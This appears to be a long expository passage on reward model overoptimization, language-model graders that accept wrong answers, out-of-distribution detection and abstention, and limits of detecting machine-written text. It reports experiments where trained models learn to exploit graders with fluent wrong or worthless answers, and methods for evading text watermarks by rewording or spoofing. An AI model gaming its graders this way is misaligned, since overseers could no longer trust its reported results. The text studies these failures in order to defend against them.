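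*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this search gets stronger. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

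They measured the strength of the search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain R in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million. The winner among 24 million would be no better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted the results for up to 60,000.

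Ordinary noise does not explain the fall in true quality. If the score were the true quality plus independent bell-shaped noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the score would be real, so the true quality would keep rising as the search got stronger. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. One possibility is rare fakes with very high scores, as in the toy case.

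Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation. Its "true" score came from another model, so the experiment could not reveal answers that fool both that model and the reward model.

### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much search a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, answers have independent qualities that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so a search can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If every answer is relevant to every question, the average gain is at most

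σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the search may use. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth comparing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searches over up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, curves based on √(ln M) and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the best gain, so this test hardly distinguishes them. A curve based on √M explained only 80.3%. Both logarithmic curves imply that additional comparisons soon add very little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would require 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

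The theorem assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when developers choose comparisons adaptively, for example by labelling the answers that a search has just found.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

For questions with a right answer, developers often use a language model as a grader and reward the answers it judges correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics in this way. The graders were given each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and they did not change during training. The table shows results for the smaller of Wang's two trained models, with graders listed by parameter count.

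| Grader | Grader's AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Trained model's accuracy, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33%, 2% |

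The best grader stayed the same, but its false positive rate almost tripled because training had replaced the original wrong answers with ones it was more likely to accept. These were usually fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Wang also ran the same training with correct labels in place of a grader. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, while no grader produced an average gain above 4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct labels, so its flat accuracy under the best grader is not evidence against that grader. But its accuracy stayed at 32% with correct labels, so its drops to 9% and 2% under other graders are evidence against those graders.

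Graders that can see the correct answer rarely accept a fluent solution with the wrong result, but some accept text that contains no solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of worthless answer and asked which kind a model would learn to exploit first. They predict this by multiplying how often the model already produces each kind by how often the grader accepts it. Suppose a model gives 256 answers per training step. If 1% of them are of one kind and the grader accepts that kind 60% of the time, it is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. A second kind that makes up 3% of answers and is accepted 30% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step, so the model should learn to exploit it first even though the grader accepts it less often.

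The model exploited the grader in 12 of the main experiment's 36 training runs. The first kind it exploited had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The model exploited the grader only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so an accepted fake gets the most credit when few honest answers succeed.

A grader's accuracy on an ordinary test was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited another with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. In Wang's experiment, by contrast, graders with a higher AUROC were generally fooled less. The difference probably comes from the test data. Wang measured AUROC on the model's own answers, which already included many fluent mistakes of the kind that later spread. The worthless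 answers in the other experiment were almost absent from ordinary output, so an ordinary test would reveal little about how a grader scores them.

The rarity of such answers also protects the grader. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers were of any of the 14 kinds. Exploitation did not occur within 300 steps unless Lyu and colleagues had added such answers to the model's earlier training data. A longer run or a larger search might still find them, but a loophole that a model almost never tries can remain unused for a long time.

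### Adding the accepted answers as negatives

When a search finds a false positive, developers can label it correctly and add it to the grader's training data. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding correctly labelled superficial answers substantially reduced such false positives. Asking graders to reason step by step did not reliably help. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), replacing an ordinary grader with a hardened one cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. The remaining ones were coherent but wrong solutions instead of mostly empty answers.

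A few labelled examples can teach a grader to reject empty answers to every question, because an empty answer is wrong whatever the question is. No similar rule works for fluent solutions with arithmetic mistakes. The grader has to check the arithmetic in each one, and more labels help only if it can learn to do that.

A model can also switch to another loophole when one is removed. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one kind of worthless answer, and the model exploited a different kind each time. They had planted the alternatives, so the runs do not show how many loopholes an ordinary grader has. But developers do need to repeat the search after each repair, as adversarial training does with images.

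Adversarial training gets its labels automatically, but repairing a grader requires a person or program that can recognise the new false positives. For arithmetic, a program can compare the result with a known answer. When people have to judge long or difficult work, a search may find answers that fool both them and the grader, and their labels would then train the grader to accept fakes.

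## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add newly found fakes to the training data only after someone recognises them as fakes. A classifier could avoid this problem if it detected that a fake was unlike its training data and gave no verdict. This is called abstention, and a classifier that can abstain is a selective classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

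The most common way to decide when to abstain is out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether an input came from the training distribution. The detector usually learns from familiar inputs alone, so in principle it could reject a kind of fake that nobody has seen before.

### Distance and confidence

Most detectors reuse a neural network already trained to sort familiar inputs into classes. For an input x, the network's second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers e(x), called features, and the last layer turns these into a probability for each class.

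Feature-based detection measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. A common score uses the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more in a feature that varies little. Confidence-based detection instead uses the network's probabilities, and its simplest score is the highest probability. If a network gives a picture a 51% chance of being a cat and a 49% chance of being a dog, the score is 0.51. Both methods reject inputs that score below some threshold.

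Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different source. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn the features that identify an aeroplane. If it relies on pointed ears, it might confidently label an aeroplane with a pointed tail as a cat.

In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. It gave photographs of dogs nearly the same features as cats, because its training had never required it to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

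A detector may fail to identify a useful feature even when the network has learned it. Suppose genuine banknotes have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a forgery differs from them by 3 in a single feature. A detector that checks only that feature has an AUROC of about 0.98. One that adds up the squared deviations in all 100 has an AUROC of about 0.67, because ordinary variation in the other 99 hides the difference. With 1,000 features, the second detector's AUROC falls to about 0.56.

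Li and colleagues found this effect in networks trained on ImageNet. When they used unfamiliar images to choose the most informative feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer could not choose them without knowing which kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

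### What an oracle can and cannot show

To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. The oracle still made mistakes on difficult datasets, where its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet.

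They call this remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle was linear and used only the network's final features. A more flexible detector, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, point out that an oracle's success may also be misleading, because a detector trained on examples from one unfamiliar dataset may learn to recognise that dataset, much as classifiers of malicious prompts can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. They trained linear detectors with and without examples from the unfamiliar dataset used for testing. The detectors trained without those examples still trained on other unfamiliar datasets.

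| Familiar data | No unfamiliar examples in training | Trained on the test's unfamiliar dataset | Trained on other unfamiliar datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The figures are AUROCs, and those in the first column come from a simple score based on distances to the class averages. On CIFAR-100, training on the wrong unfamiliar datasets gave worse results than using none. So an oracle's high score shows that the features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a detector that must handle unknown sources may have no way to find that difference.

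### Confident mistakes and harmless novelty

Another problem with confidence-based detection is that a network can be unsure about a familiar input. A photograph of a cat and a dog fits two classes, so neither gets a high probability. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to distinguish familiar ImageNet photographs that fitted several classes from unfamiliar photographs, the AUROCs were only about 0.6.

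Across 14 image networks, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures.

Li and colleagues found similar results for text, using a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A filter based on the model's confidence scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could be right to answer confidently even though the examples come from a new source.

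*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, a 2022 paper, argues that monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs should be judged by whether they discard wrong predictions. By that standard, accepting an unfamiliar input is harmless if the classifier labels it correctly. For example, a classifier that can correctly label noisy photographs of cats would be less useful if it refused them all. But changing the standard does not make fakes easier to catch, because a detector that looks for novelty will still miss a wrong prediction on an input that seems familiar.

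### Training with outliers

If familiar examples are not enough, developers can add unfamiliar ones. In outlier exposure, they train the network to classify familiar inputs correctly and to be unsure about a collection of outliers. The training objective is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the usual error on familiar inputs x with labels y. The second term penalises the network f on outliers x′ unless it gives every class the same probability, u. The number α sets the weight of the second term. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that examples fully representative of future unfamiliar inputs are hard to find, so developers use a large and varied substitute, such as a general collection of web text.

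Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network. It improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many inputs.

Adding an explicit "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. Like other negatives, the extra-class examples taught the network about things that resembled them.

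Another approach is to model the familiar data directly and reject inputs the model rates as improbable. But an input can be improbable under the training distribution without being more probable under another. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it rejects values far below 0 as readily as values far above it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the best detector instead uses a badly wrong model centred far below 0, which treats lower values as more familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs are.

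Larger networks trained on more varied data detect unfamiliar inputs better, though Li and colleagues found that progress on the hardest cases was very slow. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested networks including DINOv3-7B, a much larger successor to DINOv2, on unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every detector built on a network trained with class labels still accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

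How well a detector rejects unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on how they are unfamiliar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on a single domain, meaning one broad kind of image. One detector accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images from new classes in the same domain. Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed, which seems too harsh for images from other domains but reasonable for new classes in the same domain.

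### When the unfamiliar class was familiar

A low score can also come from a mistake in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for unfamiliar types of document that had an AUROC of 0.326. Chance is 0.5, so the detector usually ranked the "unfamiliar" documents as more familiar than the others.

The documents meant to be unfamiliar were memos. The detector was right to treat them as familiar, because the network had trained on memos and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. Balachandran removed memos from both the training data and the sample and retrained the network, and the AUROC rose to 0.911.

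If researchers mistakenly use a trained class as unfamiliar test data, the results can reveal the error. An oracle distinguishes the class almost perfectly because the network has learned to separate it from the others, while ordinary detectors do badly because they correctly treat it as familiar. Balachandran looked for this combination in 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found it in only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes that case to the similarity of the two datasets, not to the same error.

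Balachandran presents this as complementing the criticism by Li and colleagues, not rebutting it. Correcting the test did not close the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 corrected tests, oracles had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without access to unfamiliar examples matched them. The mistake also cannot explain the result of the experiment with dogs, because that network was never trained on dogs.

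### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. In their model, a learner sees labelled examples from the familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one. It must then classify inputs from a mixture of the two in unknown proportions. Detection is learnable if the learner's expected error approaches the lowest that any rule in its hypothesis class can achieve as the number of examples grows. It must do so at a known rate for every pair of distributions under consideration.

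If those pairs include all possible distributions, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice about what to reject, because genuine and fake inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain kind of banknote occurs among both genuine notes and forgeries. Whether accepting or rejecting it causes fewer errors depends on how common forgeries are. The training data contain only genuine notes and look the same whether forgeries are common or rare, so no learner can choose correctly in both cases.

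Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for distributions that never produce the same input. It applies under three conditions:

- the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way;
- for every input, some rule in the class rejects it;
- the rules can accept an unlimited number of inputs.

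Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet these conditions if there are infinitely many possible inputs. In the non-overlapping case, Fang and colleagues prove that detection with fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy that condition, but this helps little in practice. A learner could accept only images it had already seen, but there are far too many possible images for it to see them all.

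A more useful exception is that a detector based on nearest neighbours succeeds when all inputs lie in a bounded region and unfamiliar inputs are always at least some minimum distance from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues leave open the theory of detection when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are similar.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues use uniform learnability, which requires one sample size that works for every distribution. Under the weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, the learner may keep collecting examples until it has enough, and the number can depend on the distribution.

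For example, suppose tasty papayas have a softness between 6 and 8 and no fake comes within 0.5 of any of them. The learner can accept everything within 0.5 of a tasty papaya it has seen. This rule never accepts a fake. Testing it on new tasty papayas shows roughly how many real positives it still rejects, so the learner can stop collecting examples once that number is low enough. If tasty papayas could be spread over any range, no fixed sample size would always be enough.

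| What the learner can assume | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with a fixed sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one group changes smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
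| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The first row also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some rule in the class is perfect and the class is learnable in the ordinary way. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a class of rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Its VC dimension is only 1, but as with the single fake banknote, any finite set of familiar examples leaves infinitely many possibilities for the exception. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 25% in every non-overlapping case.

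The positive results may help explain why detectors often work in practice, since unfamiliar inputs are often far from familiar ones. But an adversary has an incentive to craft fakes that are close to familiar inputs.

### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary choose any inputs, but they assume that a fixed rule in the learner's hypothesis class gives each input's correct label.

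Under these conditions, a classifier has to be able to abstain. In the extreme case where every training example is the same papaya, the examples provide no information about other fruit in the market, so any rule for classifying that fruit could be wrong.

A classifier that can abstain is still vulnerable if it decides in advance which inputs to accept. Unless it rejects many inputs, it will probably accept one that it misclassifies, and an adversary can send that input repeatedly. The classifier therefore also needs to see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject. In practice, a filter could process messages in batches, or a daily check could flag images that an earlier check had let through.

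Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a category that is an interval on a line. Suppose papayas are tasty within one unbroken range of softness, and the training data contain tasty ones from 6 to 8 and untasty ones below 3. The learner can safely answer "tasty" between 6 and 8 and "not tasty" below 3. It abstains between 3 and 6 and above 8, so it makes no errors. It rejects few ordinary papayas because the market rarely sells any in those ranges.

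Now suppose every papaya in the training data was untasty. The tasty range could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. If the learner rejected every gap, it would reject almost every new papaya. Instead, it counts the unlabelled test papayas in each gap, rejects only the gaps that contain more than, say, five, and answers "not tasty" everywhere else. The true range fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most five errors.

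Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other hypothesis classes:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Find another rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

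Suppose h accepts papayas with a softness between 4.5 and 8, and 20% of the test set is unripe fruit that a trader has softened to 5. The rule "between 5.5 and 8" fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h about the trader's fruit. If ε is 5%, Rejectron rejects everything from 4.5 to 5.5 because the training data don't determine which rule is right in that range, not because it has identified the fruit as fake.

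When Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs it still accepts. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data, so step 2 considers it. If h were wrong on more than that share, the true rule would disagree with it on all of those errors, and Rejectron would not stop. An adversary therefore cannot exceed this limit by spreading fakes over many different weaknesses. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

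Rejectron also never rejects a training example, because every rule it uses agrees with h on all of them. If it rejected many ordinary inputs, it would almost certainly reject some training examples too. The same reasoning supports the sample-size guarantee for ordinary learning.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate on the test set and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs are each at most

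ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension. This holds even if the adversary knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. For intervals, d is 2. With δ at 0.05, the limit is about 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), whereas the error in ordinary learning shrinks in proportion to d/n. Reducing the limit to a tenth therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many examples, rather than the ten times needed in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can achieve a better rate than √(d/n).

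### Why the guarantee covers only ordinary inputs

The guarantee limits how often Rejectron rejects inputs from the training distribution P. It sets no fixed limit for the test distribution Q, because if every test input is of an unknown kind, the right response may be to reject them all. Goldwasser and colleagues instead relate the two rates:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q)

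TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If an adversary replaces half of the ordinary traffic, the distance is at most 0.5, so Rejectron may reject slightly more than half of all inputs. But the unaltered inputs it rejects make up at most a fraction ε of the test set.

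Goldwasser and colleagues filled half of one test set with 3,000 nearly identical copies of one misread handwritten example of each of eight letters. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, failed on the copies. Its error rate was only 0.81% on another test set, in which half of the letters were capitals that it had not trained on.

A simplified version of their method handled both tests. It trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then rejected any inputs that were clearly from the test set. The attack was effective because it used 3,000 copies, which also made it easy to detect.

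### Crafted near-copies

A careful forger can make fakes that are neither far from the training data nor repetitive. A near-copy of a real positive has almost the same features, so it is close to the training data, and a classifier will usually accept it confidently. For example, the forged banknote that differs from genuine ones in only one of 1,000 features is quite unusual in that feature, but ordinary variation in the others hides the difference from a detector that does not single out that feature.

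Rejectron can do better because it compares specific rules instead of relying on overall distance. Suppose every genuine note in the training data has a watermark and the forgeries have none. The rules "accept notes of this design" and "accept notes of this design with a watermark" both fit the training data. The two rules classify the forgeries differently, so Rejectron can reject the forgeries if its hypothesis class includes a rule that checks for the watermark.

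The method also needs enough forgeries in the test set to detect them. With ε at 1%, the guarantee allows 10,000 accepted forgeries in a test set of a million notes. That may be tolerable for spam, but a forger who needs to pass only one valuable document can stay far below the limit.

Expanding the class of rules to cover more possible differences weakens the guarantee. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, even a million training examples and a million test inputs give a limit of about 20%. If the class still lacks the necessary rule, the proof no longer applies. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the best available rule is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections will both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

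The forger needs only one flaw that the detector overlooks. Genuine notes also vary in many details, so a detector that rejected every note with an unfamiliar crease, stain or printing flaw would catch more forgeries but also reject many genuine notes.

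## When real and fake items follow nearly the same distribution

Genuine notes vary, and a forger who reproduces that variation closely enough leaves few differences for a detector to use. Beyond some degree of similarity, even an ideal detector with unlimited labelled examples makes frequent mistakes, and a short formula gives that threshold. Researchers have debated this limit mainly for text, where the fakes are essays, reviews or posts written by a language model and presented as a person's work.

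The false positives of a detector of machine-written text are the human texts it flags. Its detection rate is the share of machine-written texts it flags.

### A limit on every detector

Let M be the distribution of machine-written texts and H the distribution of human ones. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The detection rate is the probability that M gives to this set, and the false positive rate is the probability that H gives to it. The two cannot differ by more than the total variation distance (TV) between M and H, which is the largest such difference for any set of texts. So

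detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

This holds however the detector works and however many examples it trained on.

AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates x from 0 to 1. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 1,

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(x + TV, 1) dx = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
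| 0.01 | 0.510 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Suppose the distance is 0.1 and a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. A detector that reaches the limit flags 11 of the machine-written essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so nearly half of the essays it flags were written by people.

Even the best detector often falls short of the limit. If M and H (the distributions of machine-written and human-written texts) are bell curves of equal width with a total variation distance of 0.1, the best detector has an AUROC of 0.57 and catches 1.9% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate.

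The formula also works in reverse. A detector that catches 80% of the machine-written texts in a test at a 1% false positive rate shows that the distance between the two kinds of text in that test is at least 0.79. An AUROC also gives a lower limit:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

So if one detector fails on texts that another separates well, the overlap between human and machine writing cannot be the reason.

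### One text or many

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used the AUROC bound to argue that detection will get harder. They assumed that better language models imitate human writing more closely, which would reduce the distance between the distributions of human and AI text and lower the highest AUROC any detector could reach.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but call the conclusion too conservative, because people can often examine more than one text. To decide whether a bot runs a social media account, for example, a moderator can collect many of its posts. The distance that matters is then the one between whole collections of n posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, this distance is

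1 − exp(−nC + o(n)),

where C, the Chernoff information, is positive whenever the two distributions differ at all. A small difference between single posts therefore becomes a large one between collections.

Their main theorem gives the number of texts needed as roughly

n ≈ (1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − A)),

where δ is the distance for a single text and A is the desired AUROC. For a distance of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, this is 100 × 4.6, or about 460 texts. For a distance of 0.01, it is about 46,000.

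The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show only the scale. A standard inequality shows that, at a suitable threshold, the best detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at most exp(−nδ²/2). In the first case, 783 texts are therefore always enough for an AUROC of 0.99. Sometimes far fewer are enough. For example, if nine in ten machine-written texts follow exactly the human distribution and the tenth contains a phrase that people never use, the distance is again 0.1, but 38 texts give an AUROC of 0.99 because at least one of them probably contains the phrase.

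These numbers are calculated for a detector that has the exact distributions, which no detector learns from a finite set of examples. The calculation also treats all the posts as coming from one source. If a language model writes only a tenth of an account's posts, the distance per post shrinks to a tenth, and by the formula, detection takes a hundred times as many posts.

A teacher with a single essay cannot collect hundreds of samples, but a longer essay helps in a similar way because each sentence adds some evidence. But sentences in the same essay depend on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues find that such dependence increases the number of samples needed.

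In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. This gain is surprisingly large, because averaging two independent scores would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves. The pairs recombined a limited set of passages, so if some passages appeared in both training and test pairs, the classifier could have memorised them. The theory predicts a gain from adding a second passage, but the gain may be smaller on new passages.

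### How far apart human and machine writing are

Nobody can directly measure the distance between the distributions of real and fake texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), the number of possible 300-token texts has about 1,410 digits, so almost every text in any sample occurs only once.

Sadasivan and colleagues tried two ways around this. First, they trained small networks on artificial three-token texts, for which they could calculate the distance exactly, and found that the distance fell as the networks got larger. Second, they sorted the tokens of real texts into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of tokens. By this measure, text from larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was closer to human text at every sequence length.

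Merging tokens into groups can hide differences between distributions but cannot create them. The second test therefore shows that the larger models matched people better in the coarse patterns that remained after merging. It does not show that the distance between the full distributions shrank.

Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the distance between human and machine-written text from short sequences of words. As the sequences grew from one word to six, their estimate of the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.97. This method tends to overestimate the distance. They had only 500 human and 500 machine-written passages from each of two datasets, and most six-word sequences occur in just one passage, so two samples of human writing would also have looked very different by this measure.

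Successful detectors provide better evidence. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on academic peer reviews, some written by people and others by language models from 2024. In a held-out test, it caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews at a 1% false positive rate, so the distance between the two kinds of review was at least about 0.99. Unedited machine writing of that length was therefore far from the point where the bound matters. However, the figure applies only to those two collections, and any shortcut in the data, such as a difference in formatting, would contribute to it.

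No such test can show that the distance is small, because a detector that fails leaves open whether a better one would succeed.

It is also uncertain whether better models write more like people. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and this leaves traces in their writing. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, examined which words led a detector to flag machine-written local news. "If", "interested" and "questions" were among the strongest signals, because the models tended to end articles by inviting readers to get in touch. A much more capable model could keep such habits.

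However, someone who wants to deceive a detector does not have to use a model's default style. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a person could train a model to imitate a particular group of writers. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that human writing is too diverse for a model to match exactly. Their argument rules out a distance of zero between the two distributions, but a distance of 0.01 would still make single texts almost impossible to classify.

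### How a watermark increases the distance

The company that runs a language model can also make its text easier to detect by adding a watermark. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and others proposed in 2023, a secret rule uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the rule can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

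Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark makes the model choose green tokens 70% of the time. A human text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones by chance, and only about 1% of such texts contain 117 or more. A watermarked text of the same length contains about 140, and over 99.9% of such texts contain at least 117. The distance for a single token is 0.2, but 200 tokens together separate the two kinds of text almost completely, in the same way that evidence from many posts adds up for a suspected bot.

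Short texts remain difficult. With 20 tokens, a threshold of 16 green ones flags 0.6% of human texts but only 24% of watermarked ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues report that, in one test against human news articles, this kind of watermark allowed a detection rate of 99.8% at a 1% false positive rate. The distance was therefore at least 0.988. The watermark increases the distance by changing M itself, which training a detector cannot do.

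Watermarking works only for models whose operators take part. A person can avoid it by using a model without a watermark, or by having one reword watermarked text. In experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated automatic rewording reduced the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, with some loss of quality. The words in the reworded text were chosen by another model, so the large distance no longer applied. They also showed that an outsider can learn enough about the green lists from a model's output to write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. A watermark is therefore good evidence when no one has tried to remove or fake it.

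A company can also store everything its model writes and search the record for a match. This does not depend on any difference in style, but rewording weakens it too, and the company has to keep its users' conversations.

### Text detectors outside their own benchmarks

Most detectors have to manage without a watermark and learn from labelled texts. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained separately on four benchmarks. On three of these benchmarks it matched or beat the specialised detector that came with the benchmark, at least in its larger version, and on the fourth it came close to the best earlier result. They then tested each detector on the other benchmarks. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

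| Trained on | Peer reviews (IntelLabs) | Mixed text (MAGE) | Academic text (FAID) | Mixed text (MIRAGE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews (IntelLabs) | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| Mixed text (MAGE) | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| Academic text (FAID) | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
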